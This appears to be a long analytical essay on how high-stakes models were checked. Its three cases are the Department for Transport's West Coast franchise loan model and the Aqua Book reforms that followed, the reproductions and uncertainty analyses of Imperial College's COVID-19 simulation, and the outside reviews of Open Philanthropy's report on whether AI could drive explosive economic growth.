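An internal paper, which the inquiry team believed dated from January 2012, gives some reason to suspect that someone chose 1.4 for the sake of the result. In it, officials noted that a stronger link between demand and GDP would require loans "of a size that is unlikely to be deliverable by bidders", so somebody in the department knew early on that a higher value would give unusable answers. But the paper doesn't show that anyone picked 1.4 for that reason. The value also matched the formula in the contract, which the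 analysts had originally built the model to design.

Two smaller mismatches between the model and the contract had the opposite effect, each making the loans somewhat too large. The model used a GDP forecast from March 2011, while the contract used one from March 2012, and the model didn't follow the contract's rule on how much cash cover an operator must keep.

### The figures the committee chose

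The model's faults mattered less than they might have because officials didn't use its answers. On about 17 June 2012 Atkins supplied a rough first set of adjustments for the bids. The model put Virgin's loan at about £90 million. The Ready Reckoner, which was supposed to reproduce the model, gave about £72 million from the same inputs. The department blacked out most of the corresponding figures for Virgin's rival FirstGroup when it published the report. The Contract Award Committee, a group of senior officials, decided to use the Reckoner's figures because the bidders had seen only the Reckoner, although the guidance said the model's figures would be decisive. The department then told both companies what to expect.

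On 22 June Atkins noticed that FirstGroup had assumed unusually high revenue growth in the first year of the franchise. After reviewing FirstGroup's evidence, Atkins advised the department to accept about two-thirds of the extra growth. Under the published rules, a more optimistic forecast accepted for one bidder had to apply to all. Following the advice would therefore raise Virgin's expected revenue and cut its loan from £72 million to zero. FirstGroup would need a larger loan than the department had told it to expect, because the department would reject the rest of its extra growth. If the department instead rejected all of the extra growth, Virgin's loan would be about £41 million.

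Fourteen officials met on 27 June to set the loans. They asked FirstGroup for £140 million on top of the £60 million of loan and capital already in its bid, and Virgin for £40 million. Neither figure came directly from the model or the Reckoner. Laidlaw concluded that the committee's use of its discretion had lowered FirstGroup's calculated loan and raised Virgin's.

People at the meeting gave the inquiry conflicting accounts of the committee's reasons. They had discussed whether a larger loan would drive FirstGroup out of the competition and whether every bidder should provide some minimum. Some thought it odd to ask one company for a large loan and the other for nothing when the two bids looked about equally risky for the first ten years. These were reasonable concerns, but the department had told bidders that there was no minimum and had committed in writing to setting the amount by calculation.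 None of the fourteen people present mentioned the written guidance, and someone who had not taken it into account advised the committee that it was free to use discretion.

The officials also departed from the calculation without telling those above them. In a paper for the committee's meeting of 25 July, the project team wrote that FirstGroup's loan "reflects the view taken by the Department following the risk adjustments". The draft for the more senior investment committee omitted the words "the view taken by the Department following". By 2 August the senior committee was being told that officials had calculated the loan from the 500 economic paths to keep the probability of default at or below 4.4%. The minister who approved the award on 14 August received a similar statement, which was untrue.

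Virgin's supporters suspected that hostility to the company had motivated the committee's choice. Laidlaw saw no evidence of that, but he qualified the finding because the inquiry had not carried out a full search of emails. The department had also instructed his team not to ask officials about their state of mind, in case this prejudiced its own disciplinary investigations. There is better evidence for a milder motive, keeping FirstGroup in the competition. The officials saw the calculated figures, discussed the risk that FirstGroup would withdraw, and settled on a lower figure for FirstGroup. That is close to adjusting an input after seeing the answer, but it isn't proof, because the witnesses disagreed about which considerations had influenced the decision.

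### Checks that missed the model

The competition had gone through several checks. In November 2011 a red team carried out what the department called a hostile review of the franchise, which covered stations, train services and the commercial terms, but apparently not the loan. The Treasury approved the invitation to bidders without checking which version of the handbook the department was using, a question it considered too detailed for its review. The accountants Grant Thornton, hired by the department to advise on making franchises financially sturdier, were told to use the GDP Resilience Model and not to develop another. From December they asked for instructions on how to design a stress test for bids, but never received any of substance.

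The department's internal auditors had considered reviewing the competition while it was running, but officials objected, citing the timetable, a lack of staff and the other reviews already planned. The auditors agreed to carry out a "lessons learned" exercise after the award instead. One of those other reviews, by a government team that assesses major projects, rated the competition green on 18 July, three weeks after the committee had set the loans. Senior officials relied heavily on this rating, although the team had not looked at how the department calculated the loans.

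Nobody could show that anyone had audited the model itself. Witnesses remembered internal reviews, but the department had no record of them. The analysts who built the model seem to have thought their job was to provide modelling input, and that checking whether the outputs made sense was someone else's job. As part of a spending cut, the department had stopped using outside financial advisers for this competition, the first to use the new type of contract.

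One outside adviser, a partner at the law firm Eversheds, did notice the departure from the guidance. She heard about the committee's use of discretion on 29 June and raised it with the project leader and the department's lawyers within days. She recorded that they were clear the decision would not be revisited. The lawyers remembered a more low-key conversation and said they would have acted on a stronger warning. Neither side took the matter higher.

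Officials found the errors while preparing to defend the decision against a lawsuit from Virgin, which stood to lose the franchise and had been complaining about the loan calculation since June. The lawsuit forced the department to explain the model to people who wanted to find fault with it, something none of its own reviewers had required.

### The cost, and who investigated

The NAO put the cost by December 2012 at £8.9 million: £1.9 million to run the competition, £2.7 million to prepare for court and £4.3 million for advisers on the reviews that followed. This excluded compensation to the bidders for the money they had wasted, which the department estimated at £40 million, according to Rail Technology Magazine. In the Public Accounts Committee's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*, the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million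 "at the very least" and expected it to grow once the effects of delayed investment were included.

The department commissioned the inquiry, and the Transport Secretary chose its main investigator, Sam Laidlaw, who ran the energy company Centrica and was the lead non-executive member of the department's own board. Laidlaw had observed one meeting about the franchise, and a fellow board member who assisted him had attended the August meeting that endorsed the award. He disclosed both facts. He could not compel anyone to produce documents, but his team interviewed all fourteen people from the June meeting, and Ernst & Young had the model. His conclusions were severe for an insider, and he held the department responsible, not its advisers. The NAO reached similar conclusions from the same evidence.

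The Laidlaw inquiry gave no corrected headline figure and took no view on whether another company would have won. The NAO declined to comment on how large the loans should have been. The department withdrew the decision instead of correcting it.

### The Macpherson review and the Aqua Book

Ministers also asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to find out whether other departments' models had similar problems. He reported in March 2013 that departments and their agencies had identified more than 500 "business-critical" models, meaning that they drove major decisions or could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage if they failed. The quality of the checks on these models varied widely.

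Macpherson made eight recommendations. Every business-critical model should have checks suited to the risk of using it, and if time for these ran out, officials should say so openly. Specialist staff should build and check the models. Each model should have one named senior owner throughout its life. Whenever important advice relied on the model, the owner would confirm that the checks were adequate and the model suited the use. The head of each department should confirm every year that such a system was in place. Departments should plan improvements to their working culture and procedures by June 2013. A cross-government group would share good practice, and the Treasury would assess progress after a year.

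The recommendation to name an owner addresses the West Coast failure most directly. If one person had been responsible for the GDP Resilience Model, that person would have had to sign off on the change when officials stopped using it to design compensation payments and started using it to set the size of loans. The rule about time is also relevant, since Laidlaw found that the department had put finishing on schedule ahead of quality.

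The cross-government group wrote HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015), a guide to producing and checking analysis. It separates three roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis and explains the decision it will inform, an analyst does the work, and an analytical assurer checks that the analyst has tested it properly. Checking should be proportionate to the stakes and the model's complexity. For a small, simple model, the analyst's own tests may be enough. As the risk grows, the recommended checks progress from review by a colleague to review by outside experts, and then to a formal audit by an external firm. A model used to decide who could run a railway earning £720 million a year would belong near the top of this range.

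The government has since revised the guide. Its analysts list 1 July 2025 as the publication date of the new edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). In the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), an actuary who helped write the new edition describes the work and stresses openness about assumptions and uncertainty. Departments can use a *Quality assurance maturity model*, updated in September 2025, to assess how well their practice follows the book.

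### Does the system work?

It seems to have helped in rail franchising. In *Reform of the rail franchising programme*, the National Audit Office judged the department better placed to deliver value for money than in 2012, but saw new risks in delayed infrastructure work and weaker competition among bidders. When the NAO examined financial modelling across government in January 2022, it found progress since Macpherson but uneven checking, too little openness about models and too little attention to uncertainty. Marie Oldfield and Ella Haig argued in a 2021 article on the same reforms that many of the problems Laidlaw and Macpherson had described recurred in the modelling of COVID-19 in 2020, when the government relied on university models such as Imperial College's simulation.

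In July 2023 the Department for Education told English schools how much money to expect for 2024–25. In October it admitted that officials had made an error in processing forecasts of pupil numbers, and that the allocations would have cost about £370 million more than the budget allowed. The department cut the planned rise in funding per pupil from 2.7% to 1.9%, and the Education Secretary ordered a review of its checking. The error had reached published figures even though the Aqua Book had been in place for eight years, but the department found it and admitted it, although the correction was certain to anger schools.

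The National Health Service (NHS) in England published a workforce plan in June 2023 that was harder to check, because it depended on a judgement about productivity. The plan forecast how many doctors, nurses and other staff the service would need over 15 years, and it assumed that their productivity would rise by 1.5% to 2% a year. At 2%, each worker would do about 35% more after 15 years. At 1%, each would do about 16% more, and the service would need roughly 16% more people than at 2% to do the same work. A higher figure is convenient for any government that has to pay the staff, because it reduces the number needed. The NAO examined the modelling and reported in March 2024 that it could not test all of it and that some of the assumptions might be optimistic.

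Nothing in the Aqua Book stops an analytical assurer from objecting to a figure like that, but the assurer usually works for the same department as the commissioner, and often for the same managers. Laidlaw reported that, in the West Coast case, nearly every member of the board that oversaw the franchising programme also sat on, or attended, one of the two committees that were supposed to scrutinise it. Staff told him they felt inhibited about raising serious risks, partly because senior officials had seemed unreceptive when others tried.

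Laidlaw's inquiry found no evidence that ministers had demanded a particular loan or known of the flaws before the announcement. Staff were under pressure only to finish on time, but that was enough to keep a lawyer's warning from reaching anyone who could act on it. An official would find it harder to challenge an assumption that a minister favoured, because the minister could correctly reply that the evidence didn't settle the matter. The NAO's auditors can publish their doubts because they answer to Parliament, but they usually do so after the government has announced the plan. For the West Coast, the NAO recommended giving bidders access to the models behind the department's decisions, which could catch errors sooner.

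## Imperial College's COVID-19 simulation, re-run and re-coded

The forecasting model most closely associated with Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown came from a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson. The team published its main results on 16 March 2020 in a paper known as Report 9, a week before the government ordered people to stay at home. The public could not read the model's code at the time. The Aqua Book recommends outside review for models with stakes this high, but the best-documented checks on this one all came after the order.

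### How the simulation works

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) adapted a program built to plan for an influenza pandemic. The program simulates individual people and follows an infection as it spreads among them. Census figures determine how many simulated people live in each area, their ages and their household sizes. Data on class sizes, workplaces and commuting determine where they study and work. Each contact between an infectious person and someone who can still catch the virus has some chance of passing it on. About a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and the rest in the wider community.

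The speed of the epidemic depends heavily on the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune or has changed their behaviour. The team used 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. At 2.4, 100 infected people infect 240 others, who infect 576. The team assumed that each generation takes 6.5 days on average.

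The number of deaths depends on the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. The team took its estimates from Chinese cases and adjusted them for the ages of the British population, which gave 0.9% overall. The ratio varies with age, from 0.03% for people in their twenties to 9.3% for those over 80.

The team then modelled each policy as a change in how often people meet. Under "case isolation", 70% of people with symptoms stay at home for a week and cut their contacts outside the household by 75%. When schools close, families with children have 50% more contact at home and 25% more in the community. The team described these assumptions as plausible and mostly pessimistic.

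### What Report 9 projected

The model projected that if nobody responded to the virus, 81% of the population would catch it and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Demand for critical care beds would peak at more than 30 times the supply. Ferguson and his co-authors called this scenario unlikely because people would change their behaviour even without government orders.

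Simple multiplication nearly reproduces the report's most famous number, 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. About 65 million people live there, and if 81% are infected and 0.9% of those die, the total is roughly 475,000. The simulated households and commuters therefore made little difference to the number, which depended mainly on the fatality ratio. The team's 95% credible interval for that ratio was 0.4% to 1.4%. Scaling the 510,000 in proportion gives a range of about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths.

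The simulated people mattered more when the team compared two strategies, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, so that immunity builds up in the population. Suppression lowers the average number of people each case infects to below 1, so that the epidemic shrinks, and must keep it there until a vaccine arrives.

The best mitigation policy combined case isolation, quarantine for the households of people with symptoms, and social distancing for the over-70s. It halved simulated deaths to about 250,000 and cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds, but demand was still eight times what hospitals could provide. For suppression, the team kept isolation and quarantine in place and switched distancing for everyone and school and university closures on and off as critical care admissions rose and fell. With R0 at 2.4, simulated deaths over two years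 ranged from 8,700 to 39,000, depending on how early the measures were triggered. Distancing had to be in force at least two-thirds of the time. The team concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

It had reached that view only in the previous few days. It had doubled its estimate of how many patients would need critical care, based on experience in Italy and Britain, and the National Health Service had become clearer about how many it could take.

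The British government's web page for the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, describes it as the best assessment of the evidence at the time of writing and repeats the team's statement that the results had informed policy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later published the report as evidence in its investigation of government decisions, as *INQ000270159* (2023). But the government also had other models, and the lockdown it ordered was not one of the policies in Report 9. The closest was the combination of all four suppression measures, which the team said fell short of a complete lockdown because people could still go to work.

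### The cleaned-up release

Imperial didn't publish the code along with Report 9. Ferguson's group instead re-created the program with help from Microsoft, the code-sharing company GitHub and a Royal Society scheme that brought in scientists from other fields to assist with pandemic modelling. The public version is called CovidSim. In October 2020 the original program was still unpublished.

Critics attacked the quality of the code in the media, partly because the same settings could give different results. The same random seed should give the same run, but Imperial's program divided some of the work among several processors running at once. If two processors are each looking for a school place for a child and only one place is left, whichever gets there first takes it. On the next run the other may get there first, so the two children swap schools and the epidemic takes a slightly different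 course.

This was a defect, but it has little bearing on whether 510,000 was a sensible figure. Each simulated epidemic is only one of many that could have happened, and changing the seed moves total deaths by around 5% and the date of the peak by about five days. The defect mainly affected programmers, who couldn't tell whether a new answer after a rewrite came from a mistake they had introduced or from the processors finishing in a different order. In the new version, one processor handles the step that assigns people to schools and workplaces. CovidSim now gives identical output on Linux, Mac and Windows, as long as the seed and the number of parallel processes stay the same.

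### The CODECHECK certificate

The first formal outside check came from CODECHECK, a scheme run by Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, and Daniel Nüst. A checker runs the code and data that researchers submit, and the scheme publishes a certificate if the results match those reported. Mozilla supports the scheme financially, according to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Institute Fellow Stephen Eglen's Codecheck initiative confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. CODECHECK (2020) published the certificate for Report 9 on 29 May, ten weeks after the report.

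In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon of Imperial released the files for reproducing the report's main results tables. According to the University of Cambridge, Eglen used them to run the simulations, then condensed the results file from each run into two summaries with two scripts from Ferguson. His summaries were identical to Ferguson's, and when he pasted his numbers into Ferguson's spreadsheet, it produced the same tables.

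He also compared his results with those printed in March, which differed slightly, mostly by less than 5%, for three reasons. The new results are averages over ten runs with different random numbers. The team had replaced its population data, which it wasn't free to share, with an open dataset. It had also changed how the program assigns people to schools and workplaces, to fix the problem with parallel processors.

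Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes Eglen as saying that he was able to reproduce the results from Report 9. He did, but the identical match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he used Imperial's code, inputs, summary scripts and spreadsheet and would have reproduced any mistake in them. The looser match with the March figures is stronger evidence, because the code and the population data had both changed since then. It suggests that no single dataset or quirk of the old program had produced the results. Not every figure stayed within 5% of its March value. The lowest projection for the four suppression measures at an R0 of 2.4 rose 9%, from 8,700 deaths to 9,500 in the new version.

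Eglen did not review the epidemiology, nor did he set out to. A certificate of this kind would have been just as valid if Ferguson's team had assumed an R0 of 10.

A separate group was able to run the original, unpublished program. Wouter Edeling, a computer scientist at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, and colleagues in Britain, Poland and the Netherlands reproduced the Report 9 results exactly, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Their attempts on an ordinary Linux machine failed, and they didn't look into why because Imperial no longer maintained that version. The published tables therefore did come from the program Imperial had named, but that program was as fragile as its critics had complained.

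### What the Edinburgh physicists found

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), four physicists at the University of Edinburgh, did more than re-run the code. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, they wanted to reconstruct what ministers could have learned from the model in March, and to explain an odd result in one of Report 9's tables, where adding school closures to the best mitigation policy increased total deaths.

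They weren't complete outsiders. One of them had supervised testing of the code before its public release, Ferguson gave them advice and data, and the work was partly a contribution to the same Royal Society scheme that had helped prepare CovidSim. The government's research funding body paid for the work. They chose the question themselves, though, and it wasn't one that favoured the lockdown.

Their version reproduced the March projections closely. Report 9 gives the effects of mitigation as percentage reductions from 510,000 deaths. With R0 at 2.4 and the earliest start for the measures, the seven combinations of policies all come out within about 2% of the Edinburgh totals. The accepted manuscript of the paper, *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality*, also splits the deaths into those in the first wave, while the measures were in force, and those over the whole run of 800 days:

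| Measures, in force for three to four months | Deaths in the first wave | Deaths over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Case isolation and household quarantine | 252,000 | 355,000 |
| The same, plus distancing for everyone | 21,000 | 440,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s | 177,000 | 262,000 |
| The same, plus school closures | 75,000 | 357,000 |

In the simulation, closing schools prevents about 100,000 deaths in the first wave but leads to about 95,000 more deaths by the end. The epidemic stops only when enough people are immune, so the death toll depends mostly on who has been infected by then. If schools stay open, the virus spreads among the young while the over-70s distance, and little of it is left when they stop. Closing schools means fewer young people catch it at first, but cases rise again among them when schools reopen, and a third peak reaches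 the elderly after their own distancing ends. The same thing happens when everyone distances, and the second wave then needs more critical care beds at its peak than the single wave would have needed without distancing.

Ferguson and his colleagues had described this rebound in words, and their totals included the later waves. But their graph of the three-month policies showed only combinations that produced a single wave. The Edinburgh group plotted the others, so readers could see that the deaths came later.

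One objection to school closures is that children who stay at home infect their families. The physicists tested this by doubling the amount of contact within households, which hardly changed the result. They also found that the input file for the policy that protects the over-70s leaves universities open, although Report 9 states that three-quarters of them close along with the schools. Anyone who re-ran that file would reproduce the mistake. Nobody has reported how much the totals would change if the file matched the text.

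The importance of the finding on schools depends on what happens after three months. The same model produces the opposite result in Report 9's suppression runs, where distancing and closures return whenever hospitals begin to fill. With R0 at 2.4 and the earliest trigger, adding closures to the other three measures cuts deaths over two years from 85,000 to 8,700. Mitigation followed by a return to normal only postpones deaths, but the delay is valuable if a vaccine is on the way, and Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. The physicists stated that their simulations contained no vaccine. When the paper came out in October, a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects expert comments for journalists, still worried that people would take its findings out of context and apply them to universities, which by then looked like hot spots of infection.

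### A reproduction number that was too low

By the summer of 2020, researchers could compare the model with actual deaths. The Edinburgh group set the simulation to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, mostly among people infected before the lockdown, and applied all four suppression measures for 91 days from late March. They tried several values of R0 and found that those in Report 9 were all too low. An R0 between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted best, and the epidemic had to start earlier than Ferguson's team had assumed.

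The difference is larger than it looks, because infections compound. If every generation took exactly 6.5 days, the doubling time would be

d = 6.5 × ln(2) ÷ ln(R0)

which is 5.1 days at an R0 of 2.4 and 3.6 days at 3.5. Over three weeks, infections would grow about 17-fold in the first case and 57-fold in the second. Three weeks is also roughly the longest delay that Report 9 gives between a new policy and its first effect on hospital admissions. A government that trusted the lower value would have thought it had more time than it did.

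Rice and colleagues say that the model "would have produced a good forecast" if it had started with an R0 of about 3.5, and that the lack of better inputs in early March was not a failure of the model. That is a fair defence of the equations, but the suppression forecasts that ministers received were badly wrong. Report 9's lowest total for all four measures at an R0 of 2.4 was 8,700 deaths in two years, and Britain passed it in less than a month. The University of Edinburgh's press release for the study, *Simulation model reveals new information on the spread of Covid-19*, nevertheless said the results verified that the original predictions were accurate. The study had verified that the predictions followed from the inputs, but it had also found that one of the most important inputs was wrong.

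In the refit, the physicists chose R0 after seeing the deaths, and they acknowledge that changing other inputs could also have fitted the data. A good match to one spring of data therefore can't show that R0 was really 3.0 to 3.5. The attempts to refit World3 to fifty years of data have the same weakness.

The low value, 2.4, also does not look like a motivated choice. It was a judgement based on published estimates for Wuhan. It made the epidemic look slower and a lockdown look more effective, so it might have suited a modeller who wanted to promote a lockdown, though 3.5 would have alarmed ministers more. Nothing on record suggests that anyone tried several values and kept the convenient one, and Report 9 gives results for the whole range from 2.0 to 2.6.

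### Varying the inputs

Edeling's team asked how much the projections would change if the inputs were slightly wrong. CovidSim has 940 inputs. Many, such as the vaccine settings, had no effect on a COVID-19 run, and varying all the rest would have taken too much computing. CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* describes how the researchers, after discussions with Imperial, picked 60 and adjusted them by up to 20%. Trial runs narrowed these to the 19 that affected the output most. The European Union's research programme funded the work, according to CWI's *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in covid 19 pandemic simulations*.

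Even with only 19 inputs, trying three values of each in every combination would take more than a billion runs. The researchers used a method that starts with a few runs and adds more only for the inputs that turn out to matter. It needed 3,000 runs for each of two suppression scenarios from Report 9.

Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second: the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), how far social distancing reduces contact, and how long people with symptoms take to isolate. The latent period mattered mainly in the first weeks. The other two depend on how people respond when told to stay at home, and there was little evidence about that in March 2020.

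In the first scenario, the original figure was 8,700 deaths. The average across the 3,000 runs was nearly twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times the original figure, or around 50,000. The original figure was near the bottom of the range that contained the middle 68% of results. A lopsided spread is natural because deaths can't fall below zero, but a small failure of control can grow exponentially. In the second scenario, which used the highest R0 and the latest trigger in Report 9, deaths reached 50,000 after about 600 days with the standard inputs, but in under 200 days with other reasonable inputs.

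To measure this, the researchers divided each quantity's standard deviation by its average. On this measure, the inputs varied by about 20% and the deaths by 61% in the first scenario, so the model magnified the uncertainty about threefold. In the second scenario, it magnified the uncertainty twofold. The researchers argued that ministers should see a range of outcomes, as in weather forecasts, rather than a single line on a chart.

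However, the range also missed the recorded deaths, which rose sooner than most of the simulated ones in both scenarios. The researchers had fixed R0 at the values in Report 9 and varied only the other inputs, so all their runs had the slow start that the Edinburgh group had found. A minister who saw the 95% band for the first scenario in March would have had a better idea of the uncertainty than the single figure of 8,700 gave, but would still have been surprised by April. The researchers acknowledged that the range depends on which scenario someone chooses. They also pointed out that Ferguson's team had never claimed its inputs would match the deaths of the following months.

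Imperial helped choose the 60 inputs, which is a possible weak point because modellers might steer a checker away from the assumptions they feel least sure of. To address this, the researchers published the full list of 940 inputs, with the Imperial team's reasons for leaving some out. Choosing the inputs without Imperial's help would have been very hard, since an outsider can't easily tell which of the 940 are active.

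### Nobody has rebuilt it

No one appears to have rebuilt CovidSim independently. The re-coding with Microsoft and GitHub relied on the original team for the old program, the inputs and the results to compare against. The Edinburgh and CWI groups ran Imperial's own software.

A rebuild would be harder than it was for World3, whose creators printed the entire program. Report 9 describes the simulation in a few pages and refers readers to earlier influenza papers for the rest. A rebuild would still have been useful, because a programmer who followed the text would have closed three-quarters of the universities in the simulation, got totals that didn't match the published ones, and looked for the reason.

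Edmund Chattoe-Brown and colleagues did this kind of check on a different COVID-19 model, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. They wrote a new model with a different design and matched the original's outputs. The match makes a serious bug in either model unlikely, though both could still share a wrong assumption.

Every CovidSim run assumes that people have twice as many contacts at school as elsewhere, a choice that deserved more attention than it got. The figure was used because it reproduced how many children caught influenza in past pandemics. Ferguson's team also assumed that children pass on the coronavirus as much as adults do. The conclusions about closing schools depend on both assumptions, in the suppression runs, where closures save lives, and in the mitigation runs, where they lead to more deaths. Checking the code could not show whether the assumptions were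 right; that required studies of infected children.

None of the checks changed the projection of 510,000 deaths much, and later data couldn't test it because it assumed the country would do nothing. The change of policy was supported by the projection that hospitals couldn't cope even with the best mitigation, which had a wide margin for error. If the fatality ratio had been 0.4%, the bottom of the team's range, and the need for critical care had fallen in proportion, demand would still have reached about three and a half times capacity. A higher R0 would have increased demand. The suppression totals had no such margin, because a start date wrong by a week or two could multiply them several times over. Eglen's certificate covers both sets of figures, and they reproduce equally well.

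## Commissioned reviews of Open Philanthropy's reports on AI growth and risk

Outsiders checked Imperial's simulation only after the government had acted on it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, sought criticism earlier. Around 2020 its analysts began writing long reports on when advanced AI might arrive and how it might affect the world, because the answers affected how much the foundation should spend on reducing the risks. The foundation sent drafts to outside experts and published critiques alongside the finished reports, often with the author's replies.

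### The case for growth of 30% a year

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson asked whether it might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, doubling every two or three years. He called this explosive growth.

His main argument is that economic growth has sped up before, and that AI could restore the process that caused it. For most of history, a larger population produced more ideas, which improved farming, and the extra food supported more people. Estimates of ancient output are very uncertain, but on the figures he used, growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Around 1880, people in the richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. That ended the feedback between output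 and population, and income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year ever since. If AI systems could do research and every other kind of work, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output.

A growth model published by Marvin Frankel in 1962, which Davidson discusses in an appendix, shows the condition for this:

Y = A × K^(α+η) × L^(1−α)

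Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is a constant. The exponent α measures how much capital adds to output directly, and η measures how much technology improves as people accumulate capital and learn from using it. If people invest a fixed share of output and nothing wears out, capital's growth rate is proportional to K^(α+η−1). Growth therefore slows as capital builds up if α + η is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1. If the sum is 1.2, the growth rate rises by about 15% each time capital doubles. If machines could do everything that workers do, α would equal 1, and any learning would push the sum above 1.

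In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a shorter account for general readers, Davidson (2021) estimated at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century. He got this roughly by multiplying a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that it then causes explosive growth. The 30% falls between two earlier forecasts by Open Philanthropy staff, about 80% by 2100 from his colleague Ajeya Cotra and about 20% from Davidson himself. He also estimated at least a 25% chance of near-stagnation, with the world economy doubling only about every 50 years by 2100.

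### The reviewers and their questions

Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers. Davidson wrote that it had "elicited a number of reviews" of drafts and didn't mention payment. He thanked academic economists and several colleagues, including David Roodman, whose growth model the report evaluates. He also thanked someone for reviewing his code, which he published.

Reviewers received written questions about whether the report had missed any major consideration, whether it gave good reasons to expect explosive growth, and whether 30% growth by 2100 was a sensible thing to ask about. One form requested a probability of explosive growth on the assumption that AI systems could replace humans in every task, along with permission to publish the answers and, separately, the reviewer's name. Another, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, went to the economist Anton Korinek and included a note that Davidson would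 probably publish unless "game-changing considerations" came up. Neither form included a question about how likely such AI was by 2100, so these economists examined only one of the two numbers that Davidson multiplied to get 10%.

The report is about 95 pages long with its appendices, and Korinek wrote that he had not gone through all of it in detail. Another reviewer spent about seven hours reading the report and some background, thinking, and writing comments. That is enough time to examine the argument, but hardly enough to re-derive the appendices or run the code.

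### Ratios or differences

Some of the most searching criticism came from Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he called 30% growth very unlikely but declined to give a probability.

Davidson had argued that another tenfold rise in growth had some precedent, since growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%. Jones answered that this ratio depends on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows. If it was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, so history offers a precedent for a rise of that size but not for the 27-point rise from 3% to 30%.

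A simple model that Davidson built from historical data shows how much this matters. Each time world output doubles, the model multiplies the growth rate by a ratio picked at random from those seen in the past. On average, growth rose by about 40% with each past doubling. At that pace, growth starting at 3% would reach 4.2% after one doubling and 5.9% after two, and would pass 30% after seven, which takes about 75 years. That is close to the model's median date of 2093. If growth instead rose by a fixed 1.2 percentage points with each doubling, the first step would be the same, but reaching 30% would take about 150 years.

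In a note in the current web edition of Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson acknowledges that ratios bring explosive growth much sooner than differences would, and defends using them by analogy with Roodman's model. Elsewhere in the report, he confusingly calls the ratio-based model the "growth differences" model.

In his reply to Jones, Davidson accepted the direction of the criticism and said he was now less inclined to rely on the argument, though he still found it somewhat persuasive. He suggested that an economist in 1600, having seen growth rise by only a fraction of a percentage point, could have used the same reasoning to wrongly dismiss 3% growth. This is a good answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth, but it gives little help in estimating when such growth might happen.

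### Bottlenecks

Jones put the most weight on bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Food has become so cheap that agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. People spend more of their income on whatever remains hard to produce, and progress there limits how fast the whole economy can grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Self-driving cars could replace drivers, for example, but building more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

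The size of the effect came down to one number. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with unlimited productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson did the sum with what he took to be a standard value and got a fourfold rise. In the usual formula, output multiplies by

(1 ÷ share of tasks not automated)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task's output can make up for less of another's. The formula holds when σ is below 1. Davidson set σ to two-thirds, which makes the exponent 2, and 2 squared is 4. Jones's 50% would need a σ of about 0.37. He either had a lower value in mind or made a mistake, but the published exchange ends with Davidson's reply, so readers can't tell which.

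At 30% growth a year, output quadruples in a little over five years and rises by 50% in less than two. The gap widens as AI automates more tasks. With 90% of tasks automated, output rises a hundredfold if σ is two-thirds and slightly less than fourfold if σ is 0.37. Judging whether bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth therefore requires a good estimate of σ, and neither man offered evidence for his estimate.

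They moved closer on other points. Jones had calculated that 25 years of 30% growth would require ten times as much progress as in all of human history. Davidson pointed out that early progress mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer, and Jones agreed that he might have overstated the comparison. Jones also found 30% growth more plausible if it lasted only a decade or so. Davidson agreed that displaced workers and their unions could delay automation significantly, but he expected that any region that allowed automation would outgrow the others.

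### What people would want

Another economist thought the probability of explosive growth in output was about zero, even if AI could do every job. He put the probability of explosive growth in productivity at about 20%. He argued that people who became much richer would work less, with some able to retire at 35, and would spend more on things like hand-made suits, which appeal to buyers because they are slow to make. Replacing the one-third in Davidson's calculation with 20% would lower his headline estimate from 10% to 6%, and replacing it with zero would lower the estimate to zero.

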